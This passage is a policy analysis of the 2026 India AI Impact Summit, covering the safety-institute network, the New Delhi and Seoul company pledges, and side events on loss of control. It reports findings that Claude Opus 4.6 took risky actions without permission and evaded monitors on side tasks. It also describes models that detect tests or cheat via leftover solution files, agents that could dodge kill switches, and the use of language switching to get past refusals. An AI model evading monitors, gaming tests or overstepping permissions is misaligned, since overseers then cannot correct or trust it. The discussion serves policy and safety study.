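Later publications by the members don't show what the Network did in New Delhi. *Minister Josephine Teo's Visit to India for India AI Impact Summit* (MDDI, 2026), published by Singapore's government on 20 February, lists the minister's summit business. The list includes a scientific exchange on AI safety that Singapore would host later in the year, with attention to the risks of agents, but not a meeting of the Network. In July, the Singaporean institute wrote about the Network's discussions and cited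 the directors' meeting in San Diego. The British institute's July summary does not mention New Delhi either.

By contrast, the council of the Global Partnership on AI met in New Delhi on 20 February, and the OECD published the co-chairs' summary four days later. The institutes may have met privately, as technical officials often do, or held only informal conversations. Adam Beaumont of the British institute spoke on the panel about the Report, but that doesn't show that the Network met. There is no basis for crediting the summit with any decision by the Network.

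### The guide that followed in July

The members kept their promise of more detailed guidance. They met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another AI research conference, and completed their first best-practice document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document is for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test models for governments and businesses, and is based mainly on CAISI's guide.

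The guide gives "assessing the cyber misuse risk of an AI model" as one possible reason for a test, so it is more specific about danger than the February list. But it covers only existing automated tests and omits most of the methods directly relevant to catastrophic risk.

| Kind of test left out | What it measures | Why it matters for catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team tests | Whether determined users can get around safeguards | Severe misuse |
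| Agentic tests | What a model can do with tools over a long task | Loss of control and cyberattacks |
| Propensity tests | How likely a model is to behave in a certain way | Loss of control |
| Human uplift studies | Whether people do better with AI than, say, with an internet search | Help with weapons |
| Expert capability tests | Whether a model can do specialised work at a professional level | Help with weapons |

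The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) repeats these limits and adds that the guide does not explain how to interpret results. The members said they chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably start with them, as they are cheaper to run on many models. The Network may cover the other methods later.

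The guide addresses models that recognise when they are being tested, a problem that the International AI Safety Report had described in February. The members advise evaluators to report any case in which a model writes that it is being tested and to discuss how this affects the result. They warn that a model may recognise a test without writing so, and that how to measure this is still an open research question. They also describe models that cheat by looking up answers online or finding solution files left in the test environment. Their remedies include cutting off internet access and isolating the model from other systems. The attack on Hugging Face that month began in an agentic test, a kind of test that the guide leaves to other publications.

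Three institutes also published answers to the open questions, including the Canadian post on secrecy. The French institute advised evaluators with few resources to start from the decision their work will inform, and to run small tests before large ones. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) covers the testing of whole systems, often with commercial examples such as a customer-service agent that processes the wrong refund. But it also recommends comparing what an agent does with what it claims to have done, which would be just as useful for catching an agent that sends its operators false reports.

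No contributor to the series has yet given a clear public answer on risk models. Canada's post mentions a contribution by the safety unit of the EU's AI Office on the opportunities or risks that a test addresses, but the British summary lists only the other three posts. Members said in July that their next guidance would pay particular attention to agents but gave no date, and no second guide seems to have appeared by early October.

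Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, called the Network "one of the most tangible policy innovations" of the summit series. "Tangible" is fair, since the members promised a guide in February and published one in July. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) proposed linking the Network's work with the UN's scientific panel on AI, so that more countries could help decide what to measure. Her proposal would give India and other non-members a way to take part. It would also require CAISI to work with a UN process, and the New Delhi Declaration that Washington endorsed did not even mention the panel.

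## What did the frontier companies say about safety, and what did they promise?

The heads of the leading AI companies spoke from the main stage on Thursday 19 February, and that morning eleven companies made the New Delhi Commitments. The two pledges concern usage data and language testing. Neither mentions loss of control or severe misuse, although two of the companies had published worrying assessments of their newest models two weeks before.

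### What OpenAI and Anthropic had just said about their own models

On 5 February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming and other long computer tasks. OpenAI grades dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, and a grade of "High" triggers extra safeguards. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, which describes the model's abilities and risks, this was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity at launch. The company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level, but it could not "rule out the possibility". It also treated the model as High for biology, like its other recent models, and concluded that the model did not reach High for AI self-improvement.

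Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful, calling the model "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" on X (Fortune, 2026). Anyone who read only his post would think OpenAI's tests had confirmed the ability, but the company had taken a precaution because its tests were inconclusive.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the same week, Anthropic determined that the model crossed neither of two thresholds, one for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and one for automating AI research. But it added that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult". Transformer had reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic could no longer rule out serious risks, which is accurate for OpenAI but too strong for Anthropic.

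A model crosses Anthropic's research threshold if it can fully replace a junior researcher who works remotely for the company. Such a model could increase the risk of loss of control by helping build its successors faster than people can check them. Anthropic had set a series of shorter tasks as an early warning. Low scores would have shown that Opus 4.6 was safely below the threshold, but it scored above most of the cutoffs. The company therefore asked 16 of its employees whether the model could do the job, and none thought so. The evaluation group METR pointed out in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's conclusion rested primarily on this survey.

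The survey covered only sixteen employees, and their employer wanted to release the model. People who work with a model every day do notice weaknesses that a test of short tasks misses, and these employees were probably right about Opus 4.6. But a staff survey is a poor way to judge a closer case, in which half of them might say yes.

Other findings in the same document are more relevant to loss of control. Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking the user's permission. It was also better than earlier models at finishing a suspicious side task without alerting automated monitors. Anthropic thought that none of this reached a concerning level and that the model was about as well behaved overall as its predecessor.

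Anthropic also published a separate report on the risk that the model might sabotage its users' work. It had promised such reports when it released the previous model, because it knew that later models would be close to the research threshold, according to a company statement reproduced by NDTV (2026). *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026), on the security news site SOFX, emphasised that the model had knowingly supported chemical weapon development in tests, and reported that Anthropic rated the overall catastrophic risk as very low. The two findings are compatible, since a model can support such efforts in a test without giving anyone the means to build a weapon.

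### What the chief executives told the summit

Altman made the boldest predictions. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) quotes him as expecting early versions of "true super intelligence" within perhaps a couple of years. He said that at some point in its development, it would run a major company better than any executive and do better research than any scientist. He also said that by the end of 2028, more of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centres than outside them.

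Altman also said that AI urgently needed regulation and safeguards, and that the world might need "something like an IAEA" to coordinate its approach. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. In the passages quoted, Altman stressed coordination and the ability to respond rapidly when circumstances change, but did not ask for inspectors.

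The comparison is hard to apply because an inspector can weigh uranium, but a trained model is a set of files that a thief can copy. An agency for AI would have more success monitoring what developers need to train a frontier model, such as very large data centres, which are hard to hide. It would also need the consent of the governments that host them. The next day, Michael Kratsios told the summit that the United States rejected global governance of AI, so Altman's own government had no interest in his proposal.

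Altman warned most clearly about concentrated power, saying that centralising the technology in one company or country "could lead to ruin". He presented democratisation as the only fair way forward. He also called society's resilience to AI a core safety strategy, and wanted people to have time to use and understand each new level of AI before the next arrived. Releasing AI in stages benefits a company that sells each new level, but it can also improve safety, because users find the faults of a weak system before a strong one replaces it. This safety argument fails for loss of control, which may be impossible to reverse.

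Sundar Pichai of Google mentioned risk once in his prepared text, *No technology has me dreaming bigger than AI* (Pichai, 2026), published on the company's blog. He listed "addressing key risks" among the tasks of governments but did not name any risks. His passage on responsibility covered access to computing power, training for workers whose jobs change, and trust in online content, for which Google offers a verification tool called SynthID. The rest of the text was about medicine, weather forecasts for farmers and Google's $15 billion investment in India.

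Arthur Mensch, who heads the French company Mistral, argued that every government and hospital running AI needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", as Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. He was worried that a foreign supplier might withdraw the service. His phrase sounds like a reference to loss of control, but that is a different problem, because a hospital with its own button could still have an AI system that resists being switched off.

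### How much of Amodei's speech was about catastrophic risk?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in his keynote that he was concerned about "the autonomous behavior" of AI models, their misuse by individuals and governments, and economic displacement. The speech lasted a little over five minutes and runs to 769 words in Digital Watch's transcript, *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026).

How much of the speech concerned catastrophic risk depends on the counting rule. A strict rule counts only the words that name autonomous behaviour or misuse. A broad rule counts every sentence that mentions these dangers, AI's safety and security risks in general, or what to do about them. The last row of the table gives a comparison from the same speech, excluding sentences already counted in the row above.

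| What counts | Words | Share of the speech |
|---|---|---|
| Only the words that name autonomous behaviour or misuse | 14 | 2% |
| Full sentences on safety and security risks | 94 | 12% |
| Full sentences on jobs, economic disruption and how to study them | about 150 | 20% |

Even the broad count includes much that is not about catastrophe. One of the three sentences it includes is mostly about India as the world's largest democracy. The phrase "misuse by governments" could mean surveillance. Amodei did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or anything Anthropic had found in Opus 4.6.

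Amodei's one concrete offer was for Anthropic to work with India on testing models for safety and security risks, in the tradition of the AI safety institutes. India had only recently announced its own institute. The offer went further than Pichai's text, but immediately afterward Amodei said he saw an even stronger opportunity in economic research, and he spent most of the remaining time on it.

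A year earlier, Anthropic had sounded quite different. It called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and wanted the next one to prioritise democracies' lead in AI, the technology's risks, and the coming economic changes. The risks it named ranged from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to the autonomous behaviour of powerful systems. It also asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to make it easier for outside evaluators and others to measure dangerous abilities.

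By the broad rule, about 200 of the statement's 610 words, or nearly a third, concern catastrophic risk. The count excludes its passage on military competition between states. At the next summit, in New Delhi, the share was about an eighth. Risk was not at the top of that summit's agenda, and Amodei did not complain about this.

The different occasions explain part of the gap. A company can be blunt in a written statement after a summit has ended. Amodei was a guest of the prime minister and had five minutes to speak, and Anthropic had opened an office in Bengaluru that week. India had become its second-largest market, according to Nolan. None of this shows that Amodei had grown less worried, and he was still the speaker who put autonomous AI behaviour first among his concerns. But he did not mention in his speech that Anthropic had wanted a summit about such dangers.

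### What the companies promised in New Delhi, and what they had promised in Seoul

Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian IT minister, announced the New Delhi Commitments shortly afterwards. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he promised "two significant commitments" and then numbered four items, but the third and fourth repeated the second. *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, a report by the news agency IANS, confirms that there were two.

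In the first pledge, companies promised to publish anonymised and aggregated information about how people use their AI systems. India's IT ministry said this would help governments develop strategies to increase benefits while "mitigating risks associated with technological change", according to Global Government Forum. It was referring to risks to jobs and skills. The second pledge is to improve the testing of AI systems in different languages and cultures, especially those of the Global South.

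The Asia Group (2026), a consultancy, names seven international companies and four Indian developers (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket) as signatories. Vaishnaw called twelve leaders to the stage, using only their first names, so either the list is missing a company or one of the eleven sent two people.

The Seoul Commitments of 2024 dealt with a different subject, frontier AI safety. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). Sixteen companies made the commitments at first, and Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

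| | Seoul Commitments, May 2024 | New Delhi Commitments, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed both | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | The same seven |
| Signed only one | G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai; later Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax, 01.ai | Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI, Soket |
| Duties | Assess severe risks before deployment; set thresholds for intolerable risk; explain how safeguards will keep risk below them; in the extreme, do not develop or deploy the model | Publish aggregated information on how people use AI; strengthen testing across languages and cultures |
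| Deadline | A published safety framework by the Paris summit, February 2025 | Usage information by the next summit, Geneva, 2027; none reported for language tests |
| Means of checking | The published framework; public reporting, with more detail for home governments | Existing channels such as the Hiroshima reporting framework |
| Penalty | None | None |

The Seoul and New Delhi Commitments are both voluntary, but the Seoul Commitments can require much more of a company. Suppose a company finds that a nearly finished model gives novices real help with a pathogen, and that its safeguards do not stop this. Under the Seoul Commitments, it must hold the model back, even if it has spent a billion dollars on training. The UK government publicised this promise at the time. The New Delhi Commitments could never prevent a company from selling a product, and fulfilling them takes some staff time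 and computing.

The Seoul promises have a large weakness, because each company sets its own thresholds. Companies are supposed to take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, and to explain how they chose the thresholds. A company can still set a threshold that no foreseeable model will reach. But once it publishes a threshold, outsiders can criticise it and ask whether a new model has passed it.

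The companies are expected to report on their New Delhi pledges through the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries began. The OECD runs the reporting, and its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2026) describes a voluntary structure in which organisations disclose how they govern AI and manage its risks. The pledges focus less on risk than the reporting meant to check them. A company might report how it tests for misuse, but it would do so because of the Hiroshima process, not because of anything it promised in New Delhi.

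Meltzer, Mir Teijeiro and colleagues (2026), writing for Brookings, found that the first round of reporting had been useful to both the companies and outsiders, and noted the framework's broad flexibility. This flexibility helps to attract different kinds of companies but makes their answers harder to compare. The New Delhi pledges add more flexibility because signatories can choose their own tools and evaluation methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*.

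The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had been lukewarm about the summit's declaration, welcomed the companies' pledges with similar restraint. He told Fortune it was "a good sign" that there were any at all. The pledges were not about safety, but he hoped they would begin a process leading to binding agreements on it.

### What language tests can contribute to safety

Testing in more languages is a sensible promise for companies to make. It is also relevant to severe misuse, because users may get around a model's refusals by switching languages.

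For severe misuse, a model's lowest refusal rate in any language matters most, though the average across languages is informative for ordinary users. Suppose a model refuses 99 percent of dangerous requests in nineteen languages and 50 percent in a twentieth. Its average refusal rate is still about 97 percent, but a person who wants help with a nerve agent will choose the weakest language, perhaps with a translation tool, and will get an answer on half of his attempts.

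The New Delhi pledge may not lead to such tests. Vaishnaw described its aim as AI that "works effectively" across languages, which is about useful answers, not refusals. Amodei's examples of Anthropic's work on Indian languages were agriculture, legal tasks and educational content. A company could fulfil the pledge by testing crop advice in Marathi without ever checking whether its model refuses a question about pathogens in the same language. Improving the model's Marathi may then make it more useful to everyone who writes in Marathi, including the few who intend harm.

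The tests also need work. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, report on a meeting that several research and advocacy groups held at the summit. They called the pledge a massive step forward but feared it could become a "box-checking exercise". Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one published set of test questions. Developers often translate English tests, and the translations may miss what local users would ask. For example, a health test written for countries with little tuberculosis may include none of Indian patients' questions about the disease.

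Their remedy is to involve people who know both the language and the subject. Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project built an evaluation suite called Samiksha with community health workers in India, who knew which terms people use and how long an answer they want. The same method would suit tests for misuse, because checking that a Tamil answer about a dangerous procedure is correct, and not just fluent, takes a specialist who speaks Tamil rather than a general translator.

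Bhatia and colleagues also wanted evaluators who are independent of the companies, and regular publication of detailed results. This is plainly right for health advice, but if companies published the languages in which a model's weapons safeguards fail, attackers would know which one to use. The AI safety institutes had left this problem open. Companies would have to give such results to an institute or another trusted body and publish them after fixing the fault.

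Language tests contribute less to the study of loss of control, because an agent that hides its actions from its operators is equally dangerous in English and Hindi. A developer could test its agent in every Indian language without learning whether it accepts being shut down. Language may still have smaller effects, since models do not always behave the same way in different languages. Anthropic's document on Opus 4.6, for example, has a section on the model's deference to governments in local languages.

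### What usage data can contribute

The pledge on usage data has less to do with catastrophic risk, because aggregation hides rare dangerous uses. Altman said that ChatGPT had as many as 100 million weekly users in India. If ten of them were seeking help with a biological weapon, no published table of uses by sector would show them. A developer may catch these people by monitoring individual accounts, but the pledge does not cover such monitoring.

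The data could be more useful for assessing the risk of losing control of AI if companies included figures on how customers use agents. AI systems get more opportunities to escape control as people let agents run for longer with more permissions. Figures on how many customers allow an agent to spend money, or to change software without a person's approval, would help governments see how quickly this is happening. The pledge asks for evidence about jobs, skills, productivity and economic change, so companies could add figures on agents but would not have to.

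### Have the signatories delivered?

It is too early to tell whether the signatories have kept their New Delhi commitments, because the usage information is not due until the Geneva summit in 2027 and no public tally of their progress seems to have appeared by early October 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the Hiroshima framework, the reporting channel, was updated in May, but that the G7 leaders did not mention the process in their June summit texts.

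For Anthropic at least, the usage pledge required little that was new. The company had already released the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks the work people do with its models, in February 2025. Amodei told the summit that Anthropic would share more of this information with the Indian government. Other signatories could also meet the pledge by repackaging what they already publish, so it will add to public knowledge only if they start something comparable to the index.

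The Seoul Commitments are a better test because their deadline passed in February 2025. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), published ten months later, lists twelve companies with published safety policies. All twelve had signed the Seoul Commitments, which by then had twenty signatories. The other eight are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai.

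Twelve of the 20 companies had kept the most easily checked part of their promise, though some may have done so after the deadline. That is a respectable result for a voluntary pledge, and the twelve include most of the frontier developers. But it is a poor result for an agreement promoted for its reach beyond the United States and Europe, especially since the British government had boasted in 2024 that Chinese companies were taking part.

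All seven international companies that signed in New Delhi are among the twelve, so their new pledges did not fill a gap left by the old ones. They could have repeated the Seoul promises in New Delhi with no added burden, but it seems nobody asked them to. One of the seven weakened its policy four days after the summit.

### Anthropic's new policy and the Seoul promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. The company released the first version in September 2023 and was proud to be the first developer to publish such a policy. That version included a promise to pause development if adequate safeguards were not ready.

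A new version took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that promise. Transformer's headline was *The end of voluntary pauses*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with its Seoul commitment "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. If Anthropic had such a model while a rival was about to release an equally capable one, the Seoul commitment would require it to stop, but the new policy would allow it to continue. The two rules have the same effect only when Anthropic is well ahead, and a company in a close race is seldom sure of that.

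Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text allows for revision. Under its opening paragraph, as AGORA reproduces it, signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future" if the signatories publicly explain the changes and their reasons. This clause covers paragraphs I to VIII, including paragraph IV, which contains the promise not to deploy. Read literally, it allows a signatory to replace even that promise if it explains itself and still manages its risks "effectively". Anthropic published its new policy, so it has probably complied with the agreement's literal terms.

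If that reading is correct, however, signatories could withdraw the strongest promise of the summit series as soon as it became hard to keep, provided they explained why. The clause makes sense for technical matters, since a threshold chosen in 2024 may measure the wrong thing by 2026, but it makes much less sense for the decision to stop.

A serious argument for what Anthropic did is that a pause by one company might make the world slightly less safe. If the most careful developer pauses and the others continue, the others still build the dangerous models, and the careful developer has less money for safety research and less influence over governments.

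But every company in a close race can make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, nobody stops. Twenty companies made their promise jointly in Seoul for this reason, since a developer that holds back a dangerous model loses less if its rivals have promised to hold back theirs. However, none of them could be sure the others would keep their word, especially when eight had not even published a framework. A company that no longer trusts a joint promise can try to strengthen it, for instance by asking governments to enforce it, as Anthropic had asked them in 2025 to enforce transparency. If it weakens its own commitment instead, it gives its rivals a reason to do the same.

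In return, the company built the new policy around regular risk reports and roadmaps for safety work, which let outsiders examine its reasoning. METR's criticism of the staff survey is an example, since there would have been less to criticise without a published report. The reports and roadmaps serve the part of the Seoul Commitments that concerns openness, but they do not replace the promise to stop, because a company can publish a frank account of a danger and release the model on the same day.

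The New Delhi Commitments contain no thresholds and no duty to hold back a model, so five days after Amodei joined the other chief executives on stage, Anthropic could give up its promise to pause without breaking anything it had pledged there.

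## Where was catastrophic risk discussed outside the main programme?

Some of the plainest public discussion of loss of control took place at several events that AI Safety Connect organised in New Delhi during the week of the summit. The organisation holds meetings on frontier AI safety at each summit and at the UN General Assembly. On the evening of 19 February, hours after the companies announced their two New Delhi pledges, Cyrus Hodes, one of its co-founders, told an audience at the Imperial Hotel that the pledges were not enough. He said that usage data and language tests were important, but that they did not address how companies make safety decisions at the frontier, how they assess risks before release, or who holds them to account when something goes wrong. The Tribune reported his remarks in *AISC, DGA Group convene industry leaders to address frontier AI safety*.

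### AI Safety Connect's day on 18 February

The largest of these events took place at the same hotel the day before. About 250 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended by invitation. Lokmat Times' *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026) reports nine panels, as well as speeches, workshops and demonstrations of testing tools. The co-host was the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a scientific society that Stuart Russell directs. Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Amazon Web Services sent panellists. Neither the Lokmat Times article nor the Tribune's report on the Thursday evening names a speaker from OpenAI or Meta.

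The most senior politician there was Dick Schoof, the prime minister of the Netherlands. He argued that the "middle powers", the countries beyond the AI superpowers, were not powerless, because together they make up most of the world economy and many of them are part of the supply chain AI depends on. His own country is a good example, because the Dutch company ASML makes machines that every producer of the most advanced chips needs. This gives the Dutch government leverage over frontier developers that most governments lack. But in the reported parts of his speech, Schoof asked for cooperation and shared standards, and did not suggest using that leverage to obtain any particular safety measure.

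Eileen Donahoe, a former American envoy for digital freedom who now runs an investment firm, said the idea that safety gets in the way of innovation is backwards, because people and businesses won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it. This is a weak argument for precautions against catastrophe. Millions of Indians were already using ChatGPT, whatever they thought of OpenAI's safety work, and people would also place a lot of trust in an agent that behaved perfectly until it had an opportunity to escape control. Donahoe argued more convincingly that the most urgent risks cross borders, so the remedies must too.

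Lucilla Sioli, director of the European AI Office, said that 27 companies had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which helps AI companies comply with the AI Act. The code covers loss of control, and companies that do not sign it must still obey the Act. Sioli hoped the summit would consider how different countries' experience could feed into a common framework, but the New Delhi Declaration contains nothing like this.

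Several speakers came from organisations that had helped pay for the event. AI Safety Connect (2026) lists Sympatico Ventures (Donahoe's firm), the Minderoo Foundation and the Future of Life Institute as supporters. Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, opened the day with a call for regulation, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, discussed the future of frontier AI on stage with Yoshua Bengio. The funding does not weaken their arguments, but their speeches mainly show what the funders of AI safety work wanted governments to hear. The presence of Schoof and Sioli is better evidence of official interest.

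Amitabh Kant, India's former G20 negotiator, argued in his address that AI would not be fit for purpose if women, farmers and students did not use it. Nobody reported that the day ended with a joint statement or an agreement.

### Red lines and risk models

One of the day's workshops was about red lines, meaning things no developer or user may do under any circumstances. It built on the Global Call for AI Red Lines, whose signatories wanted governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines in 2026. The listed speakers included officials from Brazil, Denmark and Singapore, a member of the European Parliament, and the head of Japan's AI safety institute.

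Two participants who later published their impressions of the week were disappointed. They recalled that people in the room largely agreed on prohibitions hardly anyone would dispute, such as a ban on AI-generated images of child abuse, and said little about enforcement. Enforcement is much harder for the red lines that concern loss of control. Investigators can recognise a forbidden image, but a ban on models that deceive their operators would depend on tests, which a deceptive model might detect.

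Another session covered quantitative risk modelling, and AI Safety Connect (2026) lists 67 attendees. The same two participants singled out a presentation by the non-profit SaferAI on AI-assisted cyberattacks, which they found more concrete than anything at the main summit. A simple model of this kind divides an attack into steps and estimates how much AI helps with each. Suppose an attack has five steps and an unaided criminal has a 50 percent chance at each. He succeeds about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). If AI raises his chance at each step to 70 percent, he succeeds about 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵), more than five times as often. Modest help at every step can therefore greatly increase the overall chance of success, although the result depends on how accurate the estimates are.

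The Network of AI safety institutes left no account of its planned meeting at the summit, but the guest lists give some indication of which members had people there. On the Thursday evening, the day before Michael Kratsios's speech, a representative of CAISI, the American institute, sat on a panel about deploying frontier AI securely. Counting Adam Beaumont of the British institute and Sioli, at least five of the Network's ten members had someone in the city if the listed speakers from Japan and Singapore turned up, though this doesn't show that they met.

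### The briefing of 17 February

AI Safety Connect began its week on Tuesday 17 February with a briefing that reporters called closed-door, although at least two trade publications wrote about it. CIOL's *AI Safety Connect at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) and Voice&Data's *India summit shifts AI safety concerns from ethics to law* (2026) quote the same opening remarks in nearly the same words.

Nicolas Miailhe, the organisation's other co-founder, described two problems. The first was harm from AI systems already in use, including misinformation, risks to children and lost jobs. The second was the race towards AGI and possibly superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. He said India could not ignore that race, but that its rules also had to protect workers and families now.

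This was a sensible way to approach an Indian audience, and it resembles Josephine Teo's advice to begin with near and present dangers. But the speakers gave more concrete answers for the first half than for the second. Miailhe cited India's recent rules on synthetic content to show that a government can act before harm spreads, and those rules concern only the first half. For the second, the speakers proposed testing standards, certification and ways to verify what developers do. They wanted these to be enforceable because billions of people now use systems they cannot inspect.

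In *AI Security and Guardrails Take Focus at AI Safety Connect*, Sharma describes a more technical proposal on kill switches, probably from the same discussion. An AI application may combine several models with outside tools, so switching off one model can leave the rest running. The speakers wanted a stop signal that reaches every part of the application, and monitoring that quickly detects problems. This would help with a malfunctioning agent, but less with one that tries to avoid being stopped, since it could interfere with the signal or hide what the monitoring is meant to detect.

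Sharma also notes that Miailhe is chief executive of PRISM Eval, an AI testing company. Such a firm would gain business from compulsory testing. Speakers at the briefing openly suggested that auditing and verification could become growth industries.

### Loss of control in front of two ministers

On Friday 20 February, AI Safety Connect held a panel on the subject for policymakers inside the Bharat Mandapam. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026) contains a transcript. Russell introduced the session and named "loss of human control altogether" as one of the harms that cross borders. The panellists were Teo, Gobind Singh Deo (Malaysia's digital minister), Mathias Cormann (secretary-general of the OECD), Sangbu Kim (World Bank) and Tallinn (a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic).

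Tallinn said he worried less about how people use AI than about what was happening inside the leading companies, which were in "a cutthroat race to build superintelligence". He pointed to a photograph from the previous day in which Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did not join hands on stage. He said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called for a slowdown in Davos a month earlier, but could not slow down alone.

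In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 130,000 people had signed the call by the time of the panel. Donahoe, who was moderating, asked how such a prohibition could work. Tallinn answered that a $10 billion project is very hard even when it is legal, and impossible when it is illegal. He therefore thought the enormous sums flowing into AI made it easier to govern.

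Tallinn is right that a project of that size is hard to hide. His argument weakens if training gets cheaper, because smaller groups could then attempt the same thing in secret. A prohibition also needs a government willing to pass it, and Tallinn himself said the United States was conflicted because its economic power depended on AI. He hoped for pressure from the rest of the world, which has more people and more economic weight. Neither minister took up the idea of a prohibition.

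Cormann came closest, saying that "occasionally we should slow down" and even pause to test systems, audit them and share information. But he meant a pause to give people confidence in a system before they adopt it, whereas Tallinn wanted companies to stop building a certain kind of system altogether. Cormann's own priority was incident reporting, in which companies would tell each other and governments about failures and near misses, without commercial or legal penalties for reporting in good faith. The arrangement could grow into an international response centre. The attack on Hugging Face that July is an obvious case for such reporting.

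The ministers focused more on the practical problems they deal with in their own work. Gobind mentioned scams and deepfakes, and argued that rules have no effect without an agency to enforce them. Teo compared AI policy with setting the gap that air traffic controllers leave after an A380 takes off. She said that a minister can't guess the safe distance, so somebody has to run tests and simulations, including for tropical storms, and that airlines need different countries to reach compatible answers. For the coming year, she wanted an updated list of safety research priorities and better testing tools. Kim said that developers and governments were spending too little on safety and should budget for it when they design a system.

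### A safety network for the Global South

The same Friday, five organisations launched a research network at the summit venue. They were Digital Futures Lab in India, Balaraman Ravindran's centre at IIT Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. The session's title used the name "AI Safety Research Network", but the founders introduced the network as the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI.

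For these founders, safety depends on where and how people use a system. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example from Malawi in the session that Digital Watch transcribed. If a pregnant woman tells a health chatbot that her waters have broken, the literal English translation is that she has thrown away water, and the system may miss an emergency. Chenai Chair, who directs an African language project, said a farming tool with a male-sounding voice could make matters worse where violence against women is common. A developer in California would be unlikely to test for either problem. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda of sovereignty* (2026) similarly presents the summit's emphasis on development as a welcome challenge to the narrow agendas of earlier summits.

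The network's remit does not formally exclude catastrophic risk, but none of its five first-year projects deals with it. Abhishek Singh came closest to the subject at the launch, when he acknowledged the International AI Safety Report and the risks of frontier models. He then argued for technical tools, but his example of a missing tool was a set of benchmarks in Indian languages.

This choice has practical reasons. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said that researchers in developing countries lacked computing power and people trained in red-teaming, and that evaluators often had to study models from the outside. These problems make it hard to test whether a model could help build a weapon. A network that understands Malawian health chatbots can do more good by testing them. But somebody would then have to tell it what other institutes learn about severe misuse, and Thigo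 noted that Kenya was the only Global South country in the Network of AI safety institutes. Ravindran hoped that the new group could become one node in that Network and speak for countries without an institute.

Thigo suggested an annual red-teaming exercise and a Global South AI safety report with a broad definition of safety. Either could include catastrophic risk. Amir Banifatemi, of the technology company Cognizant, doubted that better tests would be enough, because companies faced no penalty for being unsafe and so did not treat safety as a cost.

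### Other meetings that touched on frontier risk

Also on the Friday, Partnership on AI (2026) held a panel at the Bharat Mandapam on why AI agents need oversight beyond pre-release testing. Topics included real-time monitoring, in which software tracks an agent's actions as it works, and the Frontier Model Forum's work on safety thresholds. *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva* lists speakers from organisations including Google DeepMind, the UN's telecommunications agency and the University of Pretoria.

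A governance meeting on 17 February had a wider subject, the inclusion of the Global South. CADE's *Multistakeholder AI governance event held in New Delhi* (2026) describes it as an official satellite event organised by a research centre at National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies and civil society groups. The organisers' agenda, Global Network Initiative's *MAP AI February 17 Agenda* (2026), lists a session on secure and trusted agentic AI next to one on agriculture, health and education. Judging by its title alone, the session on agents could have been about agents that evade their operators or about routine errors such as booking the wrong flight. The meeting's clearest achievement was bringing close to 50 academics and civil society leaders from developing countries to the city, a figure reported in Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi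 to Geneva* (2026).

### What participants said in private

The two participants who were disappointed by the red lines workshop also attended governance sessions at the main summit. They found the language vague and the answers to questions evasive. None of the sessions they chose covered the gradual loss of human influence to AI or the concentration of economic power. They wrote that some panellists were much more open about uncertainty and serious risk in private than they had been on stage.

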